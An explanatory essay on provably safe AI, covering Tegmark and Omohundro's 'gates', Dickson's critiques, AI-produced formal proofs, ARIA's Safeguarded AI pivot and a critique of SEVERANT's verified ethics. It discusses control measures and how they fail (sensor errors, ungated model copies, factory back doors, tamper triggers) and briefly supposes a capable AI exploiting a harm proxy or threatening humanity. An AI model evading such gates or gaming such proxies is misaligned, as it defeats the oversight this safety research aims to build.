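Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove much about the network itself, because they consider the inner workings of language models too messy. They think powerful systems with safety proofs will generally not be neural networks. The 2026 verification competition supports their pessimism, since even the winner left many of the problems about tiny transformers unsettled.

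Some researchers would rather have a neural network discover an algorithm and then turn that algorithm into ordinary code with a proof. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) calls this "vericoding". A person writes the specification, and an AI writes both the program and the proof. In the tests it reports, vericoding succeeded for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. That would make their knowledge easier to inspect but wouldn't supply missing specifications, such as a definition of which images show a stop sign.

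A gate is a small program between the AI and the world that blocks any action it can't confirm is safe. For the cart at position s, a gate can pass on any command in the safe range, from −2 − 2s to 2 − 2s, and replace every other command with 0. The cart then stays on the rail whatever the network outputs, so nobody has to prove anything about the network.

This gate still depends on the sensor. If the cart is at 0.5 but the sensor reads −0.4, the gate allows commands up to 2.8, and a command of 2.8 moves the cart to 1.9. The gate must also be the only route to the motor, which is much harder to arrange for an AI with internet access. It also doesn't restrict other copies of the same AI, which people can run without a gate. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro want all sufficiently powerful hardware to require proofs.

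### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 design, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques. Dickson wrote about both versions of the proposal in 2024, and Omohundro replied at length.

Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. The developers of the Perseverance rover used formal verification to rule out certain software faults, but they had no proof that its 2021 landing on Mars would succeed. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions. At best, Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations of reality over short periods.

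Omohundro replies that physicists do know the laws governing everyday matter, and that engineers have reliable simplified models. A proof also doesn't have to simulate every moment. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with position x and velocity v. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The energy E changes at the rate v · (m · dv/dt + k · x), which is always zero because the spring's force makes m · dv/dt equal to −k · x. So the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from the middle.

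This is a good answer to the claim about short periods, but the theorem is about an ideal spring, and somebody can push a real one. Omohundro gives a similar example from computer memory called Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. This is impossible in the usual digital model of a chip, so Omohundro wants to extend the model to include the chip's electrical behaviour. That is plausible for a device that engineers designed, but nobody designed human society or the human body to be easy to model.

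Omohundro also points to bridges, which engineers build successfully from formal rules and tables of material properties. Another participant in the discussion objected that these rules work because builders want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still build one that did. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and sees this as a reason to develop better models.

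Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require a formal definition of harm and an accurate model of the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people if it appears out of context.

Omohundro answers that a committee of experts can approve sequences and sign them cryptographically, and the synthesizer can refuse everything else, so it doesn't need to judge what is harmful. The theorem is then only that the synthesizer never makes an unsigned sequence, which is easy to state formally.

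This reply works for the synthesizer, but it drops part of the original 2023 proposal, which also included design software that would produce only designs provably safe for humans. With a list of approved sequences, a committee decides what is safe, and the proof doesn't cover its decisions. The same solution wouldn't work for a general assistant, because a committee can't approve every sentence before the assistant produces it.

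Another partial answer, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is to define safety for the whole system instead of for each part. Engineers can define a collision in terms of positions and speeds, even though nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the whole-system property is itself hard to define for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They also warn that a measurable substitute for harm may work in normal situations but fail once a capable AI optimises for it.

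Even a perfect model of physics needs data about the current state of the world. Dickson mentions a project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes at the same level of detail. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from observations and to allow cautiously for uncertainty.

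Omohundro notes that engineers routinely measure what they can't calculate, and argues that nobody should expose the public to a system whose safety is unclear. This approach avoids the need to scan brains only by forbidding anything people can't measure well enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a less restrictive method for human behaviour, in which the world model allows for everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. Suppose a robot arm needs half a second to stop, and the model assumes people can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. A person can cover at most 1 metre while the arm is stopping. If the arm starts to stop whenever someone comes within 1 metre plus its own stopping distance, it can't hit them while it is moving, whatever they intend to do.

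It is much less clear how this could work for conversation. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce such a model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting it. If the model allows every conceivable human reaction, it will include a harmful reaction to almost any message, so the AI could send almost nothing. Omohundro's replies mostly do not address this case because they focus on protecting infrastructure, such as software, chips and laboratory machines.

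Another comment on the same post supports monitoring a system while it runs, but calls this pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. Monitoring would be pointless only if the guarantee were unconditional. The cart's proof assumes a limit on the sensor's error, and a second sensor can reveal when that assumption no longer holds.

A buyer can check that a proof about a DNA synthesizer is valid, but still has to establish that the machine they receive matches the one the proof describes. Dickson points out that the machine could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and that a thorough inspection might require taking it apart. Checking a chatbot that runs on someone else's computers is harder still, because the user can't see which program is answering.

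Omohundro's solution is hardware that detects tampering and erases its keys, together with trustworthy records of where each part came from. These could answer the objection, but they don't exist yet. The hardware would make later changes harder to hide, but a back door added at the factory would already be there when the tamper detection started working. Tegmark and Omohundro list proving that a device detects every physically possible attack as an open problem. They also note that an attacker could deliberately trigger the protection to disable the device.

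### What cheaper proofs change

Dickson also predicted that AI would not give major help with such guarantees until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Dickson did expect AI to help find proofs, and in 2026 it did so on a scale few people foresaw.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude needed only limited human guidance to produce Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the Xena blog's *FLT* (2026), the proof completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems set as challenges for proof assistants. The blog's author had been formalizing a more modern proof of the same theorem.

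Proofs about software have become easier to produce too. In mid-September 2026, the security companies Zellic and V12 began a project on programs for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. By 30 October they had a Lean proof that covers a complete program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the proof is about the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The proof also covers the standard C library, whose start-up code is surprisingly complicated. One routine, which compares two pieces of text, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version they had to verify. The same routine in a simpler library for another type of processor has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

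The theorem still assumes that the processor is of one specific type, that nothing outside interferes with the program, and that Linux does not refuse its requests for memory. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, before its main part begins. Even so, the amount of human labour is now a much weaker objection to the proposal than it was in 2024.

Dickson's other objections mostly still apply. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and its proof is pure mathematics, so it required no measurements. Zellic's model describes a processor that engineers built to follow written rules. But no proof, however long, can establish whether the cart's sensor is ever off by 0.9, or whether a message will mislead its reader.

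AI may still help indirectly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose and criticise specifications, and find cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. This should be useful when people can recognise the right answer. AI could also write world models much faster than people can, but somebody would have to test them against reality, and experiments on people or ecosystems take time.

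Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general reply to doubts about world models, arguing that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately. But a burglar needs to find only one unlocked window, while a proof that the house is secure has to cover every window, door and wall. Similarly, an AI could be dangerous long before anyone had a model good enough to prove it safe.

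### ARIA's change of course

ARIA, a British government research agency, has put £59 million into a programme to develop these ideas. The programme, which Dalrymple led at first, originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work with mathematical guarantees in areas such as power grids. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gates.

The programme has since moved away from this plan. Ammann, who now directs it, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gates has become less likely. ARIA also moved £18 million set aside for training specialised AI models to tools for writing and checking formal proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway.

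ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, although existing projects can finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. This is a serious problem for gates, because anyone who can download a model can run it without a gate.

ARIA's main application is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The firewall would protect these systems from attacks by any AI, without requiring a proof about the AI itself.

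This change moves the programme towards software, where Dickson's objections are weakest because the world to be modelled is mostly other programs and chips. It doesn't refute the original proposal, but the programme, which ends in 2027, will now provide less evidence about whether guarantees can cover physical systems. Ammann also expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. One open problem on Ammann's list is how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in question, which is Dickson's objection about inspection.

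### SEVERANT's verified ethics

In 2026, an independent developer announced SEVERANT, a project that aims to build ethics into an AI system before training begins. One of its seven layers contains 21 predicates about preserving human life, truth, autonomy, humility and responsibility. The developer reports proving in Lean that the predicates are consistent and, in a separate 22-step proof, that the ones about human life take priority over the rest. The developer plans to write these rules into memory that no software can change.

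A set of rules is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. To prove this, it is enough to find one interpretation in which all the rules are true. Take these two rules about an action a:

Harms(a) ⇒ not Permitted(a)
Deceives(a) ⇒ not Permitted(a)

Suppose we interpret "Harms" and "Deceives" as false for every action and "Permitted" as true for every action. Both rules are then true, so they are consistent, but the system may do anything, including kill people. A proof that human life takes priority has the same limitation, because the priority rule can settle a conflict only after something else has determined which actions endanger life.

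Consistency is still worth proving, because no system could satisfy contradictory rules in every situation. To bind the system's behaviour, however, the developer would need a theorem such as

∀x: Permitted(x, f(x))

where x is a situation and f(x) is what the system does in it. "Permitted" would need a definition that forbids what people actually mean by harm and deception. The proof would also need a world model to connect the system's outputs with their effects, and evidence that no output can bypass the rules.

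SEVERANT is also supposed to use the rules during training, by removing any batch of examples that would push the system towards violating them. To prove that this works, the developer would need a theorem about how training on a batch changes the system's behaviour in new situations. The existing theorems about backpropagation establish that the gradient is correct, which is much weaker. Permanent memory would protect the rules from tampering but also make any mistake in them impossible to correct.
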